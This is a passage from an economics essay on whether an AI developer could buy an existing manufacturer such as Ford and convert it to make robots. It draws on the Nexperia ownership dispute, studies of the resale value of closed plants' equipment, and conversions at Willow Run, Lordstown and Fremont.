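It is hard to predict how a government would use that influence. Alexander expects it to help, and the U.S. Steel reversal suggests that a president who wants a purchase can remove the main obstacle in a few months. But Biden had blocked the same purchase even though the buyer came from an allied country and was paying cash. No American authority has had to decide whether an AI developer may buy a major manufacturer, and Congress could change the rules before one does.

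Alexander's argument also depends on what a helpful government would want in return. The U.S. government wanted steelworks in Pennsylvania and Illinois to keep making steel with their existing workers. An AI that wanted to replace those workers with robots would be asking for nearly the opposite. The government might agree in wartime, or if it feared falling behind China, but it could easily demand a veto over the conversion in return.

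## Nexperia: an owner that lost command of its factories

Governments can also step in years after a purchase closes. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) between 2018 and 2020 for all of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that grew out of Philips, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. In October 2025 a Dutch court took away Wingtech's voting rights, and Nexperia's Chinese factories then stopped taking orders from its head office. In December 2026 Wingtech still owned Nexperia and Nexperia still owned the factories, but neither owner had control.

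### Wafers from Europe, chips from China

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars, phones and appliances, and ships more than 110 billion products a year. *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs, describes two stages of production. Plants mostly in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. Customers can't use the wafers until this is done, and the Asian plants can't operate without them.

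One plant, at Dongguan in southern China, accounted for about half of Nexperia's volume before the crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, the head of the Chinese unit put the plant's share of shipments at about 70%.

### The minister and the court

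Zhang Xuezheng controlled Wingtech and was Nexperia's chief executive. Wingtech was on the Entity List, an American list of foreign companies that face export restrictions. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed in his post, according to court papers described in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 29 September the United States extended the restrictions to foreign companies that a listed company controls. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that these included Nexperia.

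The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). His order let him block or reverse decisions that could harm Nexperia's future as a European business, while ordinary production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Karremans told parliament that Zhang had been moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he largely owned, and that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites afterwards. He rejected reports that the state had taken control of Nexperia and described the state's role as supervision.

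On 1 October, several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. The court granted interim measures the same day, according to the law firm CMS, and issued a ruling on 7 October. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), reports that one of the court's concerns was Nexperia's very large wafer orders with a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang had a stake. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

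Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the Nexperia shares but has no majority of votes while the case lasts, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The court left Yuching one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and keep its access to information. The court also said that the minister's order had played no role in its decision.

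### The break with Dongguan

On 4 October China began requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nobody knew how the licensing would work or how long it would take, and customers ran short of chips. DutchNews.nl reported that production lines in the European car industry stalled for several weeks.

The Chinese units meanwhile broke with head office. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), they refused to pay for wafers, took the official company seals without permission, opened their own bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. Techzine's *The consequences of the Nexperia saga so far*, citing an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, reports that the Chinese branch declared itself effectively independent.

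Head office's one strong remaining means of pressure was the supply of wafers to Dongguan, which it stopped on 26 October. Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, told customers in a letter that the local managers had not kept to the agreed payment terms (Malay Mail, 2025). The Chinese unit called this "completely fabricated", according to *China's Nexperia rebukes Dutch firm's supply halt* (Cheng, 2025). Nexperia later said it had supplied wafers directly throughout October, which is not quite consistent with a halt on the 26th.

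Stopping wafer shipments hurt Nexperia's customers as well as the plant. According to Automotive Logistics, several carmakers began buying wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipping them to the Chinese unit themselves. The carmakers had no authority over either half of Nexperia, but they could pay both, and for a time paying worked better than head office's instructions.

China started to grant exemptions for civilian uses in November, though BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry* noted that the Chinese government had not defined "civilian". On 19 November Karremans suspended his order but kept the requirement to report any transfer of equipment or know-how. A week later Nexperia's head office published an open letter to the managers of its subsidiaries. Nexperia (2025) wrote that its calls, emails and formal demands had brought no meaningful response, and that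 customers were still reporting that they might have to stop production.

### The position in December 2026

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its existing measures in place. In May Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. In August the Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not affect its daily operations. This is believable because it had already lost the use of those companies. Nexperia then sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese units in Amsterdam for $2 billion, accusing them of building a competing supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

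On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues the ruling has no legal effect in China. The ruling also let the court-appointed officials look for investors to take a minority or majority stake in Nexperia. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest. The officials deny trying to split the company, but say Wingtech's return would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries.

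| Part of the company | Legal owner | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Nexperia B.V. in Nijmegen, with the European wafer plants and assembly in Malaysia and the Philippines | Yuching Holding, for Wingtech | interim managers and a court-appointed director; an administrator holds the votes |
| Chinese subsidiaries, including Dongguan | Nexperia B.V., with stakes in at least four frozen | local managers, under Wingtech's control according to the court-appointed officials |

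Both halves are still making chips. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and paying outside manufacturers. In May, it said in its *Company message* (2026) that it expected remaining shortages to ease during the year. The Chinese unit's top executive said in China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) that the unit had found other sources of wafers and reached mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers within 11 months of the cutoff. Each half has an interest in telling customers that it has recovered.

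The split was expensive. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts because it no longer had actual control of them, and took $1.18 billion of one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its operating income before those losses was about $414 million. Wingtech's shares fell more than 70% between January and mid-November 2026.

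### Ownership as the right to decide

Economists have two well-known theories of what an owner controls. The first comes from Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and from Hart and John Moore (1990). No contract covers every situation, and in their theory the owner of an asset is the person with the right to decide what the contract leaves open. Ownership also gives power over people. An employer can dismiss a plant manager and keep the plant, so a manager who needs the plant to earn a living has good reason to do as the employer asks.

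By this definition, Wingtech stopped being Nexperia's owner in October 2025, even though it kept legal title, because others now make the decisions it used to make. A buyer of shares is paying for the right to make those decisions, and a court can remove that right while the buyer keeps legal title to the shares.

The theory also helps explain why the two halves are separating. Suppose wafers and assembly earn 100 together but only 20 each apart. Cooperation adds 60, and an even split of that gives each side 50. If the Chinese side finds other wafers and could earn 45 alone, cooperation adds only 35, and an even split gives the Chinese side 62.5 and head office 37.5. Head office can get back to 50 by building its own assembly plants. Each side therefore gains 12.5 by building a substitute, whatever the other does, and will build one if it costs less than that. Once both have built, each gets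 50 again, minus the cost of its substitute, and a settlement adds only 10 to what they could earn apart.

The real companies had reasons to seek substitutes besides bargaining, since they needed them to keep their customers. But an owner who loses control of a plant should expect it to depend less on the rest of the business every month.

Nexperia's Dongguan plant shows that owning a company does not always give the owner control of its factory. Nexperia B.V. owned the Chinese companies and had the right to replace their managers, but it could not keep those managers out of the plant.

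### Authority and information

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) start from a different problem, which is that a boss with the right to decide may not know enough to use it. They call the right formal authority, and call actual influence over decisions real authority. In their model, the boss finds out which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds out with probability *e*. A boss who knows the answer chooses. One who doesn't will usually accept the subordinate's proposal, because picking blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore makes the real choice with probability

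(1 − *E*) × *e*

If head office understands 20% of the decisions at a distant plant and the local managers understand 90%, the managers in effect make 72% of them and head office makes 20%. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to change anything. Head office could study the plant more closely, but Aghion and Tirole show that managers put less effort into finding good projects when they expect to be overruled.

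In November 2025, Nexperia's head office could only estimate how many wafers its own plant had in stock. Almost a year later, it was still asking for financial data on its Chinese subsidiaries and getting no substantive answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). An AI that bought a manufacturer might learn the business much faster than human executives by reading every maintenance log and invoice, but local staff create those records and can withhold them.

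Head office knew what it wanted and said so in public, so ignorance on its part doesn't explain why the managers at Dongguan refused to pay for wafers or hand back the seals. Their refusal departs from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a subordinate follows the orders of an informed boss.

### Orders from two states

Both theories assume a legal system that will enforce the owner's rights. Nexperia is subject to two, Dutch and Chinese, which conflict over who may use the rights attached to the shares. Dutch judges can reassign votes in Nijmegen and fine Wingtech, and a Chinese court can freeze shares in the Chinese subsidiaries. But the Dutch judges can't send anyone to take control of the Dongguan factory, nor can the Chinese court run a wafer plant in Germany. In practice, each factory has followed whichever side its host state supported.

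China's export restrictions also limit what we can learn from the case about disobedient managers. Even if everyone at Dongguan had obeyed head office in October 2025, they could not have exported chips without a licence. The restrictions therefore partly caused the stoppages at car plants, and nobody can say how long the stoppages would have lasted if the managers had rebelled but exports had not been restricted. In July 2026 the Dutch and Chinese governments agreed to encourage the companies to settle (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). Four months later the companies were still suing each other.

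### Arm China and the company seal

Arm, the chip designer that Nvidia tried to buy, had similar trouble controlling its Chinese business, though without a dispute between governments. The business was a joint venture majority-owned by Chinese investors. In June 2020 its board dismissed the chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest, but he refused to leave. He held the company's seal, the stamp that makes a document binding on a Chinese company, and was still its registered legal representative. He kept running the business until 2022, when the local authorities registered a new legal representative.

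Arm and its main Chinese partner both wanted Wu out, so the dispute was not between a foreign owner and a Chinese one. They dismissed him, but he stayed in charge for almost two years because banks, officials and staff had no new paperwork to act on.

### How much of this could happen at Ford

These cases are weak evidence about what would happen if an American company bought Ford. If the managers of a Michigan plant opened their own bank accounts and ignored the new owner, they would have no foreign government behind them and no company seal to hold on to. A judge could order the bank to freeze the money and the police could remove the managers, probably within days.

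Ford's directors would also have a weaker case than Nexperia's did. Dutch directors must serve the company's interests, even when one shareholder owns all of it. In Delaware, where Ford is incorporated, the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary should run it for the parent's benefit. If the parent moved Ford's equipment to another of its businesses, they could hardly ask a court to suspend the parent's votes for that reason. Even in the Netherlands such intervention is rare, and the government called its own order highly exceptional.

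A domestic buyer would still depend on the people who know how the plants work. They could resign, or carry out orders slowly and to the letter, and no judge can make them share what they know. A new owner that dismissed them might not be able to run the plants.

Splitting production among plants would give small groups power over the whole company, as it did at Nexperia. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants in Flint, Michigan, shut down most of the company's North American assembly for weeks. Nobody disputed that GM owned all of these plants. The workers were bargaining under American law and didn't need to seize anything.

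Political importance doesn't require a foreign owner either. Karremans intervened over cheap chips because a large part of European industry depended on them. He was alarmed that an owner seemed to be moving equipment and know-how out of working factories to benefit another business. If an AI developer stripped Ford's car plants to build robots, Ford's workers and their members of Congress could make the same complaint, though American officials would have fewer legal powers to stop a domestic owner.

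Ford also has plants outside the United States. If an AI developer bought Ford and then fell out with the German government, managers at the German plants would have to choose between obeying an owner abroad and obeying the local government, as managers in Dongguan did.

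## Closed aerospace plants: what specialised equipment is worth to a new owner

Even if managers carry out every order, a new owner may find that the machines don't suit the job it has in mind. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009) distinguishes generic assets from specific ones. Many businesses could use a generic asset, such as a delivery van, but a specific asset loses much of its value when it moves to another user or purpose. Alexander expects AIs to begin with existing factories and make new things in them, so it matters how specific factory equipment is. Economists have measured this from the prices equipment sells for when a plant closes.

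### Three plants in southern California

American military purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their 1977 level by 1995, and many plants shut down as a result. For *Displaced Capital* (2001), Ramey and Shapiro obtained confidential sales records from three of these plants, which belonged to different companies and had made aircraft and missiles. They traced the buyers of more than 20,000 lots, from huge metal-cutting machines to cafeteria chairs, which sold for $18.7 million in all.

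Calculating how much value the equipment had lost also required its original price. One plant supplied the purchase date and price of almost everything it sold for $10,000 or more. These were only 129 lots, but they sold for $7.1 million in total.

Ramey and Shapiro adjusted each purchase price for inflation, using a price index for that kind of equipment. Then they had to separate the effect of age from the effect of changing owners. Age lowers the price of an old machine more than that of a newer one, whereas the discount for changing owners should affect both in the same proportion. Leaving out a small constant and an adjustment for rebuilt machines, their model is

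sale price = (1 − *a*) × *I* × exp(−0.090*t* + 0.0013*t*²)

*I* is the original cost adjusted for inflation, *t* is the machine's age in years and *a* is the discount that age does not explain. A ten-year-old machine tool with an inflation-adjusted cost of $100,000 is worth $46,300 after depreciation for age, which Ramey and Shapiro call its replacement cost. For machine tools *a* is 0.629, so the machine sells for about $17,200. Its owner has lost $53,700 to ten years of use and another $29,100 by having to sell.

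Across the sample, equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Hidden faults probably don't explain the low prices. The companies had closed these plants late in the downturn and were selling everything, so they weren't just getting rid of their worst machines. People in the industry also told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace firms maintained their equipment well and that machine tools had changed little.

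### From forklifts to profilers

The discount was larger for more specialised equipment.

| Type of equipment | Lots | Discount from replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forklifts and loaders | 6 | 42% |
| Machine tools | 99 | 63% |
| Measuring instruments | 7 | 63% |
| Miscellaneous, such as ovens and computers | 8 | 69% |
| Profilers | 7 | 84% |
| Large structures | 2 | 96% |

Profilers cut large sections of wing and fuselage. Those in the sample are at least 75 feet long, and few other industries work on pieces of metal that size. At another auction, reported by the Wall Street Journal, a profiler that had cost $5 million sold for $2,500. The large structures needed expensive dismantling before anyone could move them, and Ramey and Shapiro left them out of their main estimates. Most of these equipment groups are tiny, and the forklift figure has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points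 either way, but the gap between forklifts and profilers is too wide to be due to chance.

A buyer from another industry pays only for the features it can use. One company bought an aerospace wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles an hour and rented it out for $900 an hour to customers such as architects and bicycle-helmet designers. Most of them wanted only low speeds, so the tunnel's most expensive feature, its high top speed, was worth nothing to them.

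Aerospace companies accounted for less than 1% of American spending on new equipment, but they bought 24% by value of the equipment the three plants sold. They also paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment. For machine tools, this works out at roughly 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost from an outsider and 40 cents from another aerospace company. The premium was largest for newer machines and disappeared for those over about 30 years old. Aerospace buyers may have picked better machines within each type, which would make the premium look larger than it was.

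Even 40 cents is a low price from companies in the same business. They were shrinking too, and had little use for more machines.

### The time it took to sell

The plant that supplied the cost data lost some 75% of its output and workforce over four years before its owner decided to close it. The sale began 13 months later. The plant sold equipment privately for four months, then auctioned the rest in about a week. One of the plants had earlier run at very low output for almost a decade without selling anything. Ramey and Shapiro think this may have been sensible, since a company that sells its machines for 28 cents on the dollar can't reverse the decision without a large loss.

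Sellers who took their time found better buyers. Aerospace companies bought two-thirds of the equipment by value in the private sale, but only a tenth at the public auctions. The owner of the plant that sold privately had plenty of cash. The owner of a second plant had heavy debts, went straight to auction, and sold less than 5% of its equipment to aerospace companies.

None of the plants' buildings had been sold. Companies that close old factories often demolish them, because asbestos removal and other environmental requirements can cost more than the building would sell for.

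Workers' earnings fell much less than the machines' value. Ramey and Shapiro cite a RAND study of Californian aerospace workers who left their employers in the same downturn. Those who kept finding work in the state earned 4–5% less on average, though a quarter of them lost 15% or more. RAND could not follow people who left California, and some of them may have done worse. Still, a buyer planning to make something new may find a plant's workforce easier to redirect than its equipment.

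### Liquidation values in other industries

Three aerospace plants are a small sample for conclusions about industry in general. *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, by Kermani and Ma, covers 48 industries using American bankruptcy records. A company that reorganises under Chapter 11 keeps operating, but it must estimate what its assets would fetch if it closed and sold them over six months to a year. Specialist appraisers usually visit the sites and prepare the estimates. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 of these estimates from cases filed between 2000 and 2018. They divided the estimated proceeds by the assets' book value (purchase cost minus depreciation) to get a liquidation recovery rate, then averaged the rates by industry.

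For plant and equipment, including land and buildings, the average industry's recovery rate was 35%.

| Industry | Recovery rate, plant and equipment |
|---|---|
| Transportation services | 62% |
| Trucking | 54% |
| Steel and other primary metals | 43% |
| Transportation equipment, including cars and aircraft | 38% |
| Machinery | 36% |
| Electronic equipment | 35% |
| Chemicals | 24% |

These are estimates, and a company that wants its creditors to accept a reorganisation has a reason to understate what liquidation would raise. But the estimates agree with other evidence. Kermani and Ma's figure for machinery and equipment in the aircraft industry is 32%, close to the 28% from the California sales. A large bank told them that lenders typically advance 20–30% of the book value of plant and equipment. The true losses may be somewhat larger than a 35% recovery rate suggests, because book value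 ignores inflation and so is usually below replacement cost.

An auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment rated 10 out of 10 for ease of resale to other industries, while steel equipment rated only 2. Kermani and Ma's figures don't support such a wide gap, though land may raise the average for steel companies.

Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, dispute the dataset's high recovery rates for intangible assets such as patents and licences. They argue that Kermani and Ma counted proceeds from assets that never appeared on the companies' balance sheets. This objection does not affect the figures for factories.

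### What makes an asset hard to reuse

Kermani and Ma also tested whether low recovery is associated with how costly an industry's equipment is to transport, how quickly its assets wear out and how customised they are. They measured customisation by design's share of the cost of producing the asset, reasoning that a made-to-order machine needs more design work than a standard one.

All three features predicted lower recovery, and customisation mattered most by far. In the model, removing transport costs would raise the average recovery rate by 12 percentage points, removing depreciation would raise it by 11, and removing customisation would raise it by 58. With all three removed, assets would sell for about their full book value, but this is an extrapolation because no real industry comes close to having none of these obstacles. The three features, together with the share of each industry's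 plant that is equipment, explain only 38% of the variation in recovery rates between industries.

The ranking is bad news for a buyer who wants to make a different product in the factory. The buyer avoids the cost of moving the machines, but they are still customised for the old product.

### Selling in a hurry

A low price can also reflect a seller's need for cash. Aircraft are useful for studying this because one airline can use another's planes. In *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998), Todd Pulvino examined 467 sales of used aircraft. During industry slumps, banks and leasing companies bought planes at about 30% below the average market price, roughly twice the discount that other airlines got. Airlines short of money were more likely to sell to these financial buyers. There was no discount when the industry was growing.

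At Ramey and Shapiro's request, Pulvino also applied a model like theirs to 391 aircraft sales from 1978 to 1991, when airlines were expanding. The aircraft sold for about 3% less than their age would predict, a discount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Used equipment can therefore sell without a large loss if it is easy to reuse and its industry is growing.

Equipment sold in a hurry may sell at a discount partly because it has been poorly maintained. *Decomposing Fire Sale Discounts* (Franks, Seth and colleagues, 2021) found that airlines in financial trouble maintained their planes badly, and that this explained half of the discount. It found no evidence that the planes went to less productive users.

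Haste can explain only a little of the aerospace losses. The 28-cent figure comes entirely from the plant whose cash-rich owner took the time to sell privately. Even if a hurried sale had taken 30% off the price, the equipment would have been worth 70 cents, and something else would have to explain the fall from 70 to 28.

The state of the industry also affects what equipment sells for, because a downturn hurts the most likely buyers as well as the seller. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms* found that creditors recover less from companies that default when the whole industry is struggling, especially if its assets are hard to use elsewhere. Kermani and Ma found the same pattern, but it was weak. When an industry's sales grew 10 percentage points faster, recovery rates rose by only 1.5 points. Their figures assume an orderly sale over several months, so they leave out the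 pressure that Pulvino measured. A boom in car sales would help Ford get more for its presses, but most of the loss would remain.

### Bargaining over a specialised machine

Specificity also causes trouble between companies that don't intend to sell anything. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain this with a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs the printer $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 to run, so the printer breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. Moved elsewhere, it would earn only $1,000 a day after running costs.

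Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim to be short of money and offer just over $3,500. The printer will lose almost $2,000 a day by accepting, but it has to pay the financing either way, and nobody else offers more. Without a second publisher, the first could push the price down to about $2,500 before the printer did better by moving the press. The printer can take similar advantage when the publisher is making money and has a newspaper to get out that night, by claiming that the press has broken down and needs expensive repairs.

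Economists call this a hold-up. Each side can foresee it, so the printer may refuse to install anything specialised and the publisher may pay for a spare press. A long-term contract helps, but no contract covers everything, and a lawsuit takes too long for a newspaper. The other remedy is for one company to own both businesses. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who could wait and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally did not.

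Williamson concludes that companies do well to buy from outside suppliers when the assets are generic, and that the case for ownership grows as the assets become more specific and unexpected events force buyer and supplier to renegotiate. This differs from the theories of ownership applied to Nexperia, which concern who decides matters that a contract doesn't settle.

OpenAI's suppliers run less risk of a hold-up than the printer, because other AI developers could use the same chips and data centres. A factory that builds a production line for one developer's robot would have no other customer for that line. The factory's owner would want much of the money in advance, or a guarantee from someone with a steadier income. The developer could avoid negotiating these terms by buying the factory, but it would then bear any loss on the specialised equipment.

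### Cheap for whom

Specialised plants can be bargains for buyers who want them for their original purpose. Salzgitter, a steelmaker, paid one Deutschmark for Mannesmann's tube works, went on making tubes and soon made good money from them. An AI developer that wanted to build aircraft in the mid-1990s could have equipped itself for a fraction of the normal cost. For a developer that wanted to make something else, the low prices would have been a warning that the machines were worth little to most people outside aerospace.

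Buying a whole company avoids the auction because the machines stay where they are, with their operators and suppliers. The price is higher for the same reason. Kermani and Ma estimate that the assets of the median listed American company, sold separately, would fetch only a third of what investors think the operating business is worth. The buyer also pays for the other two-thirds, and may lose much of it if the factory stops making the product that earned the money.

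Suppose a nearly new car plant would cost $10 billion to replace and is also worth $10 billion as a running business. A buyer pays a 30% premium, or $13 billion. If the plant had closed, its buildings and machines would sell for $3.5 billion at Kermani and Ma's average rate. The buyer wants to make robots and must replace whatever part of the plant is unsuitable. Building a robot factory of the same size from scratch would also cost $10 billion.

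| Part of the plant that suits robots | Buy the running business and convert it | Buy the closed plant and convert it | Build a new factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $21bn | $11.5bn | $10bn |
| 35% | $19.5bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| 60% | $17bn | $7.5bn | $10bn |
| 100% | $13bn | $3.5bn | $10bn |

The running business costs $9.5 billion more than the closed plant in every row, and it costs more than a new factory even if every machine can stay. The extra money may buy time, a trained workforce and a working site's permits, none of which is included in the table. Some real discounts are much steeper than the one assumed here. When Lyondell Chemical went through Chapter 11, its plant and equipment had a book value of $9.4 billion and an estimated liquidation value of $1.6 billion, or 17% of book value.

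OpenAI could afford even the worst choice in the table. The extra $9.5 billion is less than 1% of its November valuation, and OpenAI could pay for the business in shares. But if only 35% of the plant suits robots, the developer still has to wait for $6.5 billion of new equipment to be made, and owning the car plant does not shorten that wait.

### A more capable buyer

Past auctions can't show what a plant would be worth to a superintelligence, because none was bidding. Even an ordinary winner's bid understates what the equipment was worth to them, because they only had to outbid the next person. Buyers also had to pay for transport and installation, and usually a fee of about 10% to the auctioneer, so they must have valued the working equipment at more than the seller received.

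A very capable buyer might find uses that others had missed. Some of the machines in the California sale were nearly 50 years old and still sold for a large part of their original price. Only aircraft makers used them at first, but other manufacturers later found them useful, and the machines are no longer made. An AI could look for such uses across thousands of machines, or design a product around the equipment it already had. It could also search for sellers more cheaply than a machinery dealer. But if it bought on a large scale, sellers would notice and raise their prices, as data centre owners did when AI companies needed their facilities.

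Aerospace equipment is built to make a small number of very precise parts, and Ramey and Shapiro note that industries such as carmaking need higher volumes and less precision. A better plan might get more out of a profiler, but would not make it suitable for mass-producing robot joints.

How much of a plant a new owner can use also depends on whether the previous owner paid for adaptable equipment. Managers at a car assembly plant that Ramey and Shapiro visited told them the company had spent an extra 10–15% on machine tools that were easy to reconfigure.

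## Willow Run, Lordstown and robots: from car making to a new product

An AI that took over a working carmaker could tell its engineers and workers to make robots instead of cars. Alexander's precedent is Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, from the Second World War, when the American car industry changed products on a huge scale. Today, SoftBank and Foxconn are converting a car plant in Lordstown, Ohio, to make AI servers, and Tesla has begun making humanoid robots where it used to make cars in Fremont, California.

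### Willow Run

In early 1941 the US government wanted Ford to make parts for the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated Aircraft was building in San Diego. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited and was unimpressed. Consolidated assembled its planes outdoors, where the sun bent parts out of shape, so Ford's precisely made parts might not have fitted, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a web page by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. Consolidated was aiming for one plane a day. Sorensen spent the night in his hotel room planning a factory that could make one an hour. He thought it would need 100,000 workers and $200 million, according to a local history kept by the Ann Arbor District Library.

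Ford offered to build complete bombers in a factory designed for them. In a passage from his memoirs in Strategos' *Willow Run*, Sorensen describes his first sketch of a building a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide. Construction began on 18 April 1941 on farmland Henry Ford owned, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. Willow Run had never been a car plant. The government paid for it and was its only customer.

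At first, Willow Run was to make only components, which the aircraft companies Consolidated and Douglas would assemble elsewhere. That caused problems, and by October 1941 Ford had permission to finish bombers itself, according to World War 2 in Review (2025). Even so, few complete bombers left the plant in 1942, and critics nicknamed it "Will It Run?"

Part of the trouble was that aircraft were much more complex than cars, and their constant design changes did not suit an assembly line, as The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber Wing Assembly, Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant, 1944* explains. Ford's method relied on expensive tools that made thousands of identical parts, so a small design change could make a tool useless. Ford also struggled to keep workers, because the plant was a long drive from Detroit when petrol and tyres were rationed, and the army drafted thousands of the plant's employees.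 Ford opened a training school and spread the work over almost 1,000 of its own and other companies' factories, while the government built housing near the plant.

By March 1944, 35 months after construction began, Willow Run was completing a bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. The plant had nearly 50,000 workers at its peak, according to San Diego State University's *Willow Run*. That was half of Sorensen's estimate. The 63-minute rate applied only to working hours at the plant's best. Between September 1944, when Ford finished its 6,000th B-24, and the end of production the following May, it built another 2,685, or about 11 a day.

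Alexander is therefore right about the three years. On Astral Codex Ten, he attributes the speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. The list is fair, and it doesn't include an existing factory. The government got its bombers by placing an order and paying for a new plant, without buying any Ford shares. For an AI developer, Willow Run is a better argument for a large contract than for a takeover.

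Carmakers did convert many existing plants during the war, to make engines, guns and military vehicles. But the government had stopped civilian car production in early 1942, so those plants had no income from cars to lose, unlike Ford's pickup plants today.

### Lordstown: three owners after General Motors

General Motors made cars at its very large Lordstown plant for more than fifty years, closed it in 2019, and sold it to Lordstown Motors, a start-up that wanted to build an electric pickup there. The start-up listed its shares in 2020, and investors soon valued it at billions of dollars, but it built only a few dozen trucks for customers. The parts for each truck cost more than the selling price. The company ran short of cash and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

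Lordstown Motors needed much less from its plant than a robot maker would, since a pickup is a vehicle with a steel body, wheels and seats. But it lacked a truck it could build at a profit, and owning the plant did nothing to solve that problem. A superintelligence might have designed a better truck.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, bought the plant in 2022 to make electric vehicles for other companies. In August 2025 it sold the plant to SoftBank for $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank acquires Foxconn's Ohio facility to build Stargate AI servers*. That is about $60 for each of its 6.2 million square feet. Foxconn's chairman said in an interview quoted in WFMJ's *Foxconn will manufacture data center equipment in Lordstown* that SoftBank owns the site and all the equipment, while Foxconn runs the plant. Each company owns half of the venture that will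 make data-centre equipment there.

SoftBank, which is investing heavily in AI, succeeded in buying the car plant and avoided most of the obstacles in the earlier cases. It bought a single plant from a willing seller, which stayed on to operate it. The plant had no union contract or public shareholders.

SoftBank planned to spend up to $3 billion on converting the building, eight times the purchase price, and to start production in early 2026, according to Parameter's *SoftBank invests 3 billion in Ohio factory to build OpenAI data centers*. Stamping presses and paint shops are no use for making servers. SoftBank seems to have wanted a large site quickly, and Foxconn's stated reasons for choosing Ohio included timing: "if we wait too long, it won't work" (quoted by Manufacturing Dive).

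The Business Journal reported that conversion work was already under way in September 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* (2026), by the AI research institute Epoch AI, still described the plant as being retooled. The same month, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Foxconn Plans Manufacturing Growth at Lordstown Plant* (2026) reported that Foxconn was turning it into a hub for AI components and server racks, with an expansion planned for 2027. Neither gives output figures, so it is unclear whether the plant had met its early-2026 target. A data centre is also under construction on the site. Epoch AI expects it to have cost $8.1 billion by early 2027, more than twenty times what SoftBank paid for the car plant.

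### Fremont: robots where cars used to be

Tesla's conversion is much closer to what Alexander has in mind. In January 2026 the company announced that it would stop making its two oldest models, the Model S and Model X, and use their part of the Fremont factory to make Optimus, its humanoid robot. The City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026) corrected reports that all car production there would end. Tesla would keep making the Model 3 and Model Y there, which sell far better.

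Tesla gave up little income by closing its Model S and Model X line at Fremont. The line could make 100,000 cars a year, but recent sales had been about 30,000, according to Digital Today (2026). Tesla closed custom orders at the end of March and ended regular production in early April, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). It built the last of 350 special cars in May, and Tesla says it then removed the assembly line in 46 days, as reported in Noqta's *Tesla Tears Down Its Model S/X Line in 46 Days* (2026).

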